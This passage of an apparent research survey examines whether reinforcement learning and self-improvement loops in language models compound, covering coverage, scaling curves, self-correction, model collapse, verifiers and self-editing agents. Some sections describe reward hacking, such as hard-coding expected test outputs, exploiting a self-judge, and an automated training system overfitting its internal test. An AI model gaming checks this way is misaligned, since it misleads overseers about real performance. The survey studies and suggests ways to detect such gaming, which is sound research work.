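They also followed the problems that the base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable later. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, the score on 256 tries rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This training avoided the dead zone because they gave each wrong answer a score of −1 without subtracting the group average, so every failure pushed the model away from the answer it had just tried and towards others.

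The full method, which concentrates training on unsolved problems, raised the one-try score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 28.5 to 37.1 per cent and left the 256-try score at 78.5 per cent. A standard method cut the 256-try score to 68.7 per cent. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the 256-try score rose from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, which is only three more problems. The experiments are better evidence that RL need not reduce coverage than that it can increase coverage much.

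In October, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, reported results in both directions. They trained models from two families, Qwen and Gemma, on 48,000 mathematics problems. Coverage at 1,024 tries mostly fell in mathematics, but on BoxNet, a planning task that the Qwen base model rarely solved, it rose from 34 to 51 per cent. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change on a coding benchmark. No general rule that RL expands or shrinks coverage survives these results:

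| Tested by | Task and training method | One try, before → after | Many tries, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | leg counting, ProRL | 4 → 28% | 40 → 30% (1,024 tries) |
| Wu and colleagues | hard graph colouring, ProRL | 12 → 96% | 100 → 100% (2,048 tries) |
| Chen, Zheng and colleagues | AIME 2025, standard RL | 7.4 → 10.8% | 53.3 → 46.7% (256 tries) |
| Chen, Zheng and colleagues | AIME 2025, focus on unsolved problems | 7.4 → 9.9% | 53.3 → 63.3% (256 tries) |
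| Cheng and colleagues | BoxNet, RL on mathematics | 3.8 → 9.9% | 34 → 51% (1,024 tries) |

Even the BoxNet gain doesn't prove that the model learned a new way to reason. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that RL can raise or lower coverage merely by changing how often a model uses each strategy it already has. If a useful strategy is rare enough, it won't appear in 1,024 tries by the base model. If RL then makes that strategy common, the results look the same as if the model had learned a new one.

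Research on the models' internals hasn't settled the matter. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features related to reasoning that were indistinguishable from zero early in RL and clearly present at the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that RL changes which outputs a model favours but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. Both could be right, since RL might create some features and leave others unchanged.

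The distinction matters less for compounding than it first appears. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. Suppose a task needs 50 correct steps. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time completes the task about once in 70,000 tries. At 95 per cent per step, it succeeds about once in 13. The model has learned no new steps, but it can now easily solve the task within 100 tries, and the task has left the dead zone. Greater reliability can therefore allow a model to solve new problems, provided that they consist of steps it can already sometimes do.

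### The loss of variety

A model that always tries the same approach can't discover that another works better, so losing variety can stop later improvement. Cheng and colleagues compared the strategies that a base model and an RL-trained model used on 240 questions, with 16 answers per question from each. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 before RL to 2.66 after it. But 12.7 per cent of the RL model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the base model's 16 answers to that question. In one coding problem, every base answer compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the RL model's 16 used binary search, which repeatedly halves the range to be searched. Sixteen answers are a small sample, so the base model may already use some of these strategies occasionally. If it used a strategy 5 per cent of the time, there would be a 44 per cent chance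 that none of its 16 answers included it.

The narrowing seems strongest on problems the model trained on. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) finds that a model's answers to such a problem resemble one another more than its answers to an unfamiliar problem do, and that the difference is large enough to reveal which problems a developer used for training.

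Randomness in a model's wording is a poor measure of variety in its answers. Wu and colleagues found that some RL models became less predictable from token to token while their final answers became more uniform. Yue and colleagues found that an RL model still solved fewer problems than its base model over many tries, even after they raised the randomness of its output to match.

A model can gain new strategies by learning from a stronger one. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, beat its base model however many tries each was given. This helps smaller models catch up, but the strongest model has no stronger model to learn from.

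### Where the training curves flatten

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how scores rise with RL computing power. They fitted the curve

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where R is the share of unseen test problems solved per try, R₀ is the starting score, C is the computing power used so far, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the amount of computing power that yields half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Their preferred recipe, ScaleRL, had a B of about 2 in one set of experiments. At that value, three times C_mid yields 90 per cent of the gain and nine times yields 99 per cent, so the last threefold increase buys very little.

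Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model and used it to forecast the model's score at 100,000 GPU-hours. The actual result followed the forecast closely. In their comparison of recipes, the fitted ceiling for ScaleRL was 0.61.

But the ceiling depends on the model, dataset and recipe. In one early version of the recipe, calculating the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write longer answers also raised it. A larger model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's score with a sixth of the RL computing power. Progress between generations therefore need not flatten when a single run does, because engineers, or AI systems helping them, can change the recipe and start again from a better model.

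Fitting a curve with a ceiling also partly assumes that a ceiling exists. A share of problems solved can't exceed 100 per cent, so every such score must level off eventually, even if the model keeps getting better at harder problems. An early fit can also miss a ceiling or suggest one that isn't there. Cheng and colleagues found that over the first 200 updates, a curve with a ceiling and one that rises steadily with the logarithm of computing power fitted almost equally well. By 350 updates, the run trained on mathematics followed the steady curve more closely, while the run that also included coding had levelled off.

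Budgets also limit how far RL can expand. According to Khatri and colleagues, the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1-Zero used only 3.75 per cent as much computing power as its pretraining. Starting that low, a laboratory can expand RL tenfold without greatly increasing its total spending, but it can't do this many times. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, therefore predicts that AI progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizeable share of computing power. If this one writer's forecast proves correct, the recent speed-up came from a temporary expansion of RL and was not compounding.

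### Models that set their own problems

If a fixed list of problems runs out, a model could write new ones as it improves, which would give it something like AlphaZero's ever-stronger opponent. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for coding, in which one model both proposes and solves the problems. As proposer, it writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. As solver, it must work out the output from the program and input, a possible input from the program and output, or the program from examples. The computer checks the answer, so correctness doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

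The proposer's reward is zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails. Otherwise, it is one minus the solver's success rate. A problem that the solver gets right in one of eight attempts gives a reward of 0.875, and one that it gets right in seven gives 0.125. The reward is therefore highest for problems that the solver only occasionally solves, so the proposer has to pose harder problems as the solver improves.

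Coding models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning (RL) without any problems written by people, gained an average of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively across coding and mathematics tests. Larger models gained more, as compounding would require, but three sizes of one model family trained by one method are weak evidence. The models had also been pretrained on human text, so only the RL stage did without human-written data.

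R-Zero, another 2025 system, removes the outside check as well. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes it as the first "ungrounded" self-play method, in which the model produces both the questions and the answers it trains on. Nothing outside the loop corrects the model's confident errors. The paper proposes an alternative, R-Few, which uses a small number of human examples to guide the questions and selects those of medium difficulty.

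Some systems keep improving over more rounds of training than others. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains models to search for information, the first round brought substantial gains. Results after the second depended on model size, and further rounds added little or nothing. *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, raised an 8-billion-parameter model's visual mathematics score from 50.7 to 54.1 per cent in three rounds. Average accuracy was still rising in the fifth round, when it reached 56.6 per cent, but five rounds are too few to show whether the gains would continue. Compounding also requires that one round makes the next round's gain larger or reduces the resources it needs, and neither system's results show this.

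### Signs of a plateau and of reward hacking

A plateau often shows first in the mix of training problems, as those the model already solves reliably take up a larger share. In the 20-pass run by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, problems that the model solved at least seven times out of eight grew from 16 to 64 per cent of the training weight, leaving little to learn from. After the fifth pass, success on the training problems rose from 69 to 77 per cent, but the score on separate test problems stayed at about 72. A developer who watched only the training score would have thought the model was still improving. Another warning is a fall in the share of problems the model solves at least once in many tries, which can begin while its one-try score is still rising.

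A gap between training and test scores can also come from reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the intended task. For instance, if a coding exercise checks only five inputs, a model can write a program that stores the five expected outputs. More training then makes the model do this more often. The survey by Chen and colleagues reports that models trained on their own judgements learn to exploit the judge, which makes an outside verifier especially valuable. The best check is to use tests that were never part of training and have a person read some of the highest-scoring answers.

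Some gains are harmless but misleading. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues accepted a correct boxed answer anywhere in a response, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark. Part of what looks like better reasoning after RL is therefore better presentation. Wu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which RL improved scores even with noisy or spurious rewards. A developer can test for this by repeating a short run with random rewards. If most of the improvement remains, it did not come from the verifier.

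## How to judge gains from self-criticism and self-generated data

Reinforcement learning works well in mathematics and coding because a program can check the answers. Most tasks have no such program, and the easiest substitute is the model's own judgement. A developer can have the model revise individual answers, or train it on the answers it rates highest. Both methods depend on how well the model can tell its good answers from its bad ones.

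### When revising an answer helps

Suppose a model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly and then reviews every answer. It flags a wrong answer with probability t and a right one, by mistake, with probability f. It rewrites each flagged answer, and the new version is right with probability q. Accuracy after one round is

0.6(1 − f) + (0.6f + 0.4t)q

The first term is the share of answers that are right and that the model leaves alone, and the second is the share that it rewrites and gets right. With t = 0.5, f = 0.1 and q = 0.5, accuracy rises to 67 per cent. If the model can't tell right from wrong and flags both equally often, with t = f = 0.3 and the same q, accuracy falls to 57 per cent. The model flags a similar number of answers in both cases (26 and 30 per cent) and rewrites them equally well, so the difference comes almost entirely from which answers it flags.

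If a is the accuracy before the review, revising helps only when

t / f > a(1 − q) / ((1 − a)q)

With q = 0.5, the model must flag wrong answers at more than 1.5 times the rate of right ones when a = 0.6, and at more than 19 times the rate when a = 0.95, because it then has many more right answers to spoil. A stronger model therefore has to be a much better critic to avoid lowering its accuracy.

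### Self-correction with and without an answer key

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 write an answer, criticise it and rewrite it up to four times. The gains were large on tasks that depend on taste. Raters preferred GPT-4's revised dialogue replies to its first drafts 74.6 per cent of the time. In mathematics, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9 to 93.1 per cent. ChatGPT reported that everything looked good on 94 per cent of the mathematics problems, so almost nothing changed, and t and f were both close to zero. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to 5 points or more.

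*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) then tested whether earlier successes had depended on such outside help. In one version, an answer key stopped the revisions as soon as the model had the right answer. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised with the key | Revised twice without it |
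|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Using the answer key to decide which answers to revise sets f to zero, so revision cannot lower the score. On multiple-choice questions, the key also eliminates a wrong option. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so after a wrong first choice, random guessing among the other four finds the right answer within two tries half the time. This alone would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8 to about 88 per cent, so most of its apparent self-correction could be lucky guessing.

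Revision can also look good because it uses more computing power than a single answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues compared a debate between copies of GPT-3.5 with a majority vote over the same number of answers. With nine answers, the debate scored 83.0 per cent on GSM8K and the vote scored 88.2 per cent. A poor first prompt can also make revision look good. One Self-Refine task required a model to write text containing a long list of given concepts, and the instructions for the critique described the task more fully than the instructions for the draft. When Huang, Chen and colleagues improved the draft instructions, the first draft scored 81.8 per cent, and revising it lowered the score to 75.1 per cent.

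A fair test withholds the correct answers from the model, gives both methods the same number of model calls and the same instructions, and counts how many answers change from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Any gain should also be weighed against the computing power used. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes a comparison of 34 ways to use extra computing power on an answer, including revision, voting and debate. The best gained 7.1 points over ordinary step-by-step reasoning but used about 20 times as much computing power.

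### Models trained to correct themselves

The models in these experiments date from 2023, and nobody had trained them specifically to revise their reasoning. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes SCoRe, which trains a model to do this by rewarding correct second attempts at problems with known answers. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the rate at which the model fixed wrong answers rose from 9.5 to 14.5 per cent, and the rate at which it changed right answers to wrong ones fell from 15.8 to 1.4 per cent. The second attempt scored 4.4 points higher than the first. The larger change was in the formula's f, since the model mainly learned to leave right answers alone.

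SCoRe also worked in coding, where second attempts scored 12.2 points higher than first attempts on the HumanEval test. A simpler method trains the model on ready-made pairs of wrong and corrected answers. It did nearly as well as SCoRe at repairing a fixed set of faulty programs but made the model worse at revising its own, which suggests that a model needs practice on its own mistakes.

A model that gets better at solving problems doesn't necessarily get better at checking solutions. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that models trained only to produce solutions became little better at verifying them, and some became worse. Training small models to verify their own solutions made them much more accurate at doing so and better at judging other models' solutions. They also needed far fewer tokens to solve a problem.

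So the claim that language models cannot correct their own reasoning no longer holds in general. But SCoRe needed known answers during training, even though the finished model can revise without them. The model learned when to keep or change an answer through feedback from an external verifier, and this training is hard to provide in subjects without an answer key.

### Two training loops, round by round

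Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, built an early loop in which a language model learned from its own reasoning. In each round, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, wrote out its reasoning and an answer to each training question. The program kept the reasoning that led to the known right answer and trained the model on it, and the resulting model wrote the reasoning and answers for the next round. Training restarted from the original GPT-J every time, so gains carried over between rounds only through better worked solutions.

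This loop stops when the model solves no new problems, because it learns nothing from its failures. To fix this, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the right answer to each failed problem as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then removed the hint and trained the model on that reasoning as if it had found the answer unaided. With hints, accuracy at adding two-digit numbers rose from under 1 per cent to 32 per cent after one round. After 16 rounds, overall accuracy on sums of up to five digits was 89.5 per cent.

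The same loop can produce a large gain on one test and a small one on another. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J's score rose from 36.6 to 68.8 per cent without hints and to 72.5 per cent with them, nearly matching a version of GPT-3 that was 30 times larger. On GSM8K, its score rose only from 3.1 to 10.1 per cent after 36 rounds, and hints added 0.6 points.

The verifier in STaR is an answer key, so these results are weak evidence about self-judgement. The key also checks only the final answer. On a five-option question, a random guess is right one time in five, and the model is then trained on whatever reasoning came with it. When the STaR team made the model's output more random to get more solutions, more of them reached the right answer by bad reasoning, and the trained models were worse. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that this kind of training often makes a model's confidence a less reliable guide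 to whether it is right, which is a problem for any later loop that uses confidence as its verifier.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model score its own answers instead of using an answer key. They first trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of judging answers. In each of two rounds, the model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each out of 5, averaging three scorings. The team paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest and trained the model to be more likely to write the better one.

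| Measure | Before self-judged training | After round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of answers | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Mathematics, coding and reasoning (out of 10) | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| GSM8K | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Average length of answers | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The second row is the most relevant to compounding because the model improved at judging as well as writing, and a better judge can supply better training data. But the gains did not grow. The win rate rose by 5.4 points and then by 5.1, although the second round used 75 per cent more pairs. The model's accuracy as a judge rose by 1.7 points and then by 1.3. Yuan and colleagues expect the effect to saturate.

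Some of the rise in the win rate may not reflect better answers. GPT-4 decided the winners, the answers more than doubled in length, and model judges tend to favour long answers. Yuan and colleagues found the same trend when they compared answers themselves without knowing which model had written them, but this check was small, covering only 50 prompts. The loop was also not fully closed, because a fixed model wrote the new prompts and an outside model, Claude 2, helped choose which checkpoints to keep.

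Later methods try to improve the judge itself. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also rates its own judgements and trains on those ratings. This aims to keep the judge improving, because a judge that stops improving limits the quality of the feedback and leads to reward hacking. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly in mathematics, and has the model judge individual steps instead of whole answers.

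### Where the gain comes from

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) directly measures where the improvement comes from when a model teaches itself. The model writes many answers and keeps those it rates highly. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of the full set. If 60 of 100 answers are right, and the model's ratings remove 20 wrong answers and no right ones, then 60 of the remaining 80 are right. Accuracy rises from 60 to 75 per cent, so the gap is 15 percentage points. Training on the kept answers can then move the model towards 75 per cent accuracy.

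In this example, the next round may gain nothing, because the model has learned to avoid the errors it could recognise and rates its remaining wrong answers as right. Song and colleagues found that the gap fell to about zero within a handful of rounds, and that larger models did not take longer to get there. The variety of answers also shrank.

The experiments used 128 answers per question from several families of models. With nearly every way of rating answers, the smallest models had no positive gap, even though they got some answers right. With some rating methods, the gap as a share of the possible improvement rose steadily with the computing power used for pretraining. This gives some support to compounding between generations, because a larger model can gain more from its own judgement. Within one generation, repeating the loop still soon stops producing gains. Most models also gained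 nothing on retrieving facts, since checking a fact such as a date takes the same knowledge as stating it.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain the gain as "sharpening". Self-training can't add information that the model lacks, but it can make information the model already has easier to use. Suppose a model begins an answer with word A with probability 0.6 and word B with probability 0.4. The most likely continuation after A has a probability of 0.4, so that whole answer has a probability of 0.24. The most likely continuation after B has a probability of 0.9, so that whole answer has a probability of 0.36. A program that always picks the most likely next word starts with A and misses the most likely full answer. Generating many answers and keeping the most likely one can find it, and training on the results makes the model give it straight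 away.

Huang, Block and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks and found that choosing the most likely of 50 answers often worked better than picking the most likely word at each step. Training on the chosen answers preserved a significant part of the benefit in the cases they tried.

Sharpening also has a limit. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the model's own probability for it. In the simplest case, each round squares the odds between two answers. If they start at 60 and 40 per cent, the favourite rises to 69, 84 and 96 per cent over three rounds, whether or not it is right. Suppose the favourite is right on 70 per cent of questions and the other answer is right on the rest. Accuracy then rises quickly, from 54 to 68 per cent in three rounds, but can never pass 70. The model's confidence compounds on every question,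 so it becomes almost certain of a wrong answer on the remaining 30 per cent.

### Model collapse

A model trained repeatedly on its own output without good selection can also lose what it had learned. Suppose a model is trained on ten different texts and reproduces each exactly as often as it appeared in the training data. Ten texts are drawn from it at random to train the next model, and the process repeats. On average, only 6.5 of the original ten texts survive the first round, because some are drawn more than once and others not at all. A lost text can never return, so eventually only one text remains, even though every model reproduces its training data without error. The chance that two texts drawn from the model differ falls from 90 per cent at the start to an average of 31 per cent after ten rounds and 11 per cent after twenty.

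Researchers call this model collapse. Chen and colleagues cite the best-known demonstration, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. Shumailov's team trained each new model on the previous model's output, and the models first lost the rare parts of the original data and then degenerated. The rare parts go first because a random sample is most likely to miss them. If one text in 100 mentions a certain disease, a random sample of 100 texts will contain no mention of it 37 per cent of the time.

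The usual reply is that developers can keep the original data. In the example, suppose each model trains on the ten original texts plus ten generated ones. Each original then makes up at least a twentieth of the training data, and the chance that two texts differ settles at about 87 per cent instead of falling towards zero. Keeping the real data stops the loss of variety, at least in this simple case, but making the model better than its data still requires some way of selecting better answers.

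No one knows how much outside material a loop needs. Chen and colleagues cite Hector Zenil's argument that a system degenerates if the share of outside information in its training shrinks towards zero. They accept that fully closed loops degrade, but point out that practical systems don't have to be fully closed. Collapse is therefore a weak objection when a laboratory keeps its old data and checks the new data, though it remains a strong one for a model that learns only from itself.

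### What a closed loop needs

AlphaZero learned only from its own games without collapsing. Tom Schaul's position paper, *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024), considers when a system that receives no new information from outside can keep learning. As Chen and colleagues summarise it, such a system can master any skill if its feedback is informative and matches the real goal, its experience covers enough of the subject, and it has enough capacity to store and use what it learns.

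AlphaZero got its feedback from the rules of the game and its coverage from self-play. The rules also contained all the information needed for good play, and computation could extract it. But computation alone can't reveal the result of an experiment that nobody has run. The self-rewarding loop's weak point is its feedback, because a preference for long answers doesn't match the goal of better ones. Model collapse is a failure of coverage. Schaul's three conditions concern what a system can eventually learn, not how quickly, so a system could meet all three and still improve more slowly each year.

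### Does a stronger verifier mean stronger improvement?

Chen and colleagues rank verifiers by reliability:

| Verifier | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | a program that checks each step of a proof | the proved statement may not be the one people meant |
| Running the output | a test suite for code | the tests can miss errors |
| Learned judge | a model trained on human ratings | it has biases, and training can exploit them |
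| Self-assessment | the model's confidence, or agreement among its answers | it can share the errors it is meant to catch |

They argue that the strength of self-improvement follows this order, but call it a qualitative pattern and "not a measured law". A good test would keep the model and task fixed and change only the verifier. The GSM8K results for GPT-3.5 come close, since an answer key raised the score by 8.4 points and the model's own review lowered it by 1.2. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) reports that giving GPT-4.1 programs that check its output raised its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, from 34.7 to 51.7 per cent. In competition mathematics, where a short program can check less of the work, the score rose from 36.7 to 43.3 per cent.

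Other results don't fit the order. Majority voting uses only agreement among a model's own answers, yet it raised GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K from 76.7 to 88.2 per cent, which is higher than the score from revision with the answer key. Voting had more answers to choose from, and a perfect verifier given the same nine answers would have done at least as well. So the order describes the quality of the signal, but the gain also depends on how a system uses it. Chen and colleagues themselves cite a method that improved mathematics, science and coding using only unlabelled questions and the model's own checks. They also cite coding runs with a genuine pass-or-fail reward where performance rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero.

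Comparisons across subjects are harder to interpret. Proof checkers and test suites exist mainly for mathematics and code, where practice problems are plentiful and progress is easy to measure. Faster improvement in these subjects could come partly from those advantages rather than entirely from the verifier.

The kind of mistakes a verifier makes matters as well as the number. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right. One verifier rejects half of the right answers and all of the wrong ones, so it is correct 70 times, and everything it accepts is right. Another accepts all of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, so it is correct 80 times, but a quarter of what it accepts is wrong. The less accurate verifier supplies cleaner training data, though it may discard unusual solutions that the model needs to learn from. *Veritas* (2026) presents a system that writes verifiers automatically and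 compares them with the official ones on Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks. The generated verifiers mostly err by rejecting correct work, while the official ones more often err by accepting wrong work. Whether verifiers that agree better with the official verdicts produce better rounds of self-improvement remains untested.

The order is therefore a reasonable guide to how far a developer can trust a loop, but a poor predictor of the size of its gains. It also suggests that judging research plans, which no program can score, will be hard to automate. Chen and colleagues cite SoundnessBench, in which twelve leading models judged 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from conference submissions. The models were consistently too optimistic, which means they have a low t in the revision formula. A laboratory that relied on them would use its computing chips on plans that human reviewers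 had found unsound.

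## How to test whether gains spread to other skills and to the improver

If practice in mathematics and coding improved a model's other skills, the model might get better at judging research plans even without a program to score them. Researchers call this transfer. Compounding across skills also needs a second kind of transfer, in which getting better at tasks makes a model better at producing improvements.

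### What mathematics training does to other skills

A clean way to test this is to train a base model on one subject and compare it with the original on many others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did this with Qwen3-14B-Base, an openly available model with 14 billion parameters, and about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy by RL, rewarding correct final answers, and another by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked examples. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote those examples, and the team kept only those with correct answers.

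| Test (score in per cent) | Base model | After RL | After imitating the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, coding | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench, planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA, medicine | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| IFEval, following precise instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
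| CoQA, conversational questions | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| HaluEval, spotting invented facts | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

The RL copy improved on all twelve tests, including the four not shown here, while the imitating copy got worse on seven. RL on mathematics raised science and coding scores by 11 to 15 points, but medicine by less than 3 and instruction-following by less than 1.

Some of the base model's scores are suspiciously low. HaluEval normally requires a yes-or-no verdict, so random guessing should get about half the answers right. The base model scored 36 per cent and the imitating copy 2 per cent, which suggests that many of their answers were not in the format the scoring program required. The same problem may explain much of the jump in planning, which was about 55 points under both training methods. It would be fairer to show the base model a few examples of the required format first,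 then count only the gains over its resulting score.

Low starting scores also distort the summary figure, so the individual scores are a better guide. Huan and colleagues' transferability index is a model's average relative gain outside mathematics divided by its average relative gain in mathematics. The RL copy's index for other reasoning tasks is about 80 per cent, but it falls to about 15 per cent without planning, where the copy's score rose sixfold. For tasks that need little reasoning, leaving out CoQA cuts the index from 29 to about 5 per cent. A third copy, trained to imitate answers without long reasoning, has an index of over 700 per cent because its mathematics score barely improved while its planning score rose sharply.

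Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 released reasoning models and found that gains consistently transferred better in those trained by RL than in those trained by imitation. The models also differ in training data and in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is stronger evidence, though it covers only one base model.

### Why some skills gain and others lose

One explanation is that mathematics teaches general reasoning habits. Huan and colleagues looked for tokens that each trained copy ranked differently from the base model. In mathematics, RL mostly promoted words that organise an argument, such as "But" and "So". When asked to write a resignation email, the RL copy produced 14 tokens whose rank had changed, while the imitating copy produced 158. These included "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", so the imitating copy had carried its habit of long deliberation into a task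 that didn't need it.

This supports a related explanation, that RL does less damage because it changes the model less. Huan and colleagues used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, to measure how far each copy's predictions had moved from the base model's. On instruction-following, it was 0.019 for the RL copy and 0.283 for the copy that imitated short answers. But the size of the change can't be the whole explanation. On tasks that need little reasoning, the internal activity of the RL copy and the long-reasoning imitator had changed by almost the same amount (36.9 and 38.2 on the study's measure), yet the RL copy averaged 53 per cent on those tasks and the imitator 21 per cent.

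The experiment also varied both the training method and the source of the training text. The RL copy learned from its own answers, while the others learned from text by another model. Fine-tuning a copy on its own correct answers, as in STaR, would show whether the difference comes from RL or from the source of the text. For a model that must teach itself, the source could matter more.

Another possible explanation is that training on mathematics only made existing skills easier to use, because Qwen had already been pretrained on code and science. Repeating the experiment on base models pretrained with different amounts of code would test this. Gains can at least spread to tasks the base model does poorly, as when RL on mathematics improved Qwen's planning on BoxNet.

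The training and test subjects all had answers that a program could check, which limits what we can conclude from these results. Gains from training on mathematics may spread unusually well, or researchers may train on it mainly because its answers are easy to check, and we can't tell which from an experiment that trains only on mathematics. A model that gains 11 points in coding also has not necessarily become better at judging which experiment to run next.

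Transfer would help gains compound if it made later training more productive. For instance, practice in mathematics could help a model sometimes solve coding problems that it had always failed. To test this, a developer could train one copy on mathematics and then coding, train another on coding alone with the same total computing power, and compare their coding scores. If the first copy scored higher, the mathematics practice would have improved its coding more than the same amount of computing power used for extra coding practice.

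### Systems that change part of their own improver

It is harder to study whether gains spread to the improver, because most experiments let only part of the improver change. The improver usually consists of a language model and a surrounding program, called a scaffold or harness, which supplies instructions and tools and selects which changes to keep. Changing the program takes few resources, so researchers usually leave the model's parameters unchanged.

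STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer (Zelikman et al., 2024), is an early example. Its improver is a short program that asks a language model for better versions of another program. STOP then applies the improver to the improver's own code. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a review of how researchers test such systems, reports that the rewritten improver beat the original with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. The benefit of rewriting therefore depended on the model's ability.

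The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, applies the same idea to a coding agent that edits its own code, while the language model inside the agent stays fixed. The system tests the edited versions on coding tasks and keeps an archive of them, so that a later edit can start from an older version if changes to the newest one don't help. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. The newer system judges changes by test scores instead.

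The design relies on the second kind of transfer. It assumes that an agent that codes better should also be better at editing its own code. But Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a finding from work on a related system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that an agent's own score can diverge from its descendants' performance. An archive that favours high scorers may therefore under-represent the best improvers.

The Mendel Gödel Machine, another descendant of this line, carried some of its coding gains over to unfamiliar tasks. During its evolution, accuracy rose from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent on 60 tasks from the Polyglot coding benchmark. The finished program then raised scores by 10.0 points on SWE-bench Pro and 13.3 on SWE-bench Multilingual, neither of which had guided its evolution. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, run for comparison, produced a program that lost 3.4 points on SWE-bench Pro. The benchmarks differ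 in difficulty, so the points aren't strictly comparable, but the Mendel Gödel Machine's gain on Polyglot was a poor predictor of its gains on the other two benchmarks.

### Four rounds of automated training research

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name, built at Amazon, that changes training recipes instead of an agent's code. The system's task was to improve a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model for a public logic-puzzle competition. In each of four rounds, eight identical coding agents started from the same model, data pipeline and training code. One ran the unchanged recipe to measure noise. The other seven each tried a different kind of change, launched the training, fixed failures and reported the results. Another agent then rewrote the search policy, a document listing what the next eight agents should try and avoid. This agent could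 not change the rules it followed when rewriting the policy.

| Round | Internal test | Public leaderboard | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 | recipe written by people |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | better basic training settings |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | combined earlier gains, but noise began to hide small ones |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 | pushed up the internal test by fitting its weakest subject |
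| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 | rebalanced the data and distrusted the internal test |

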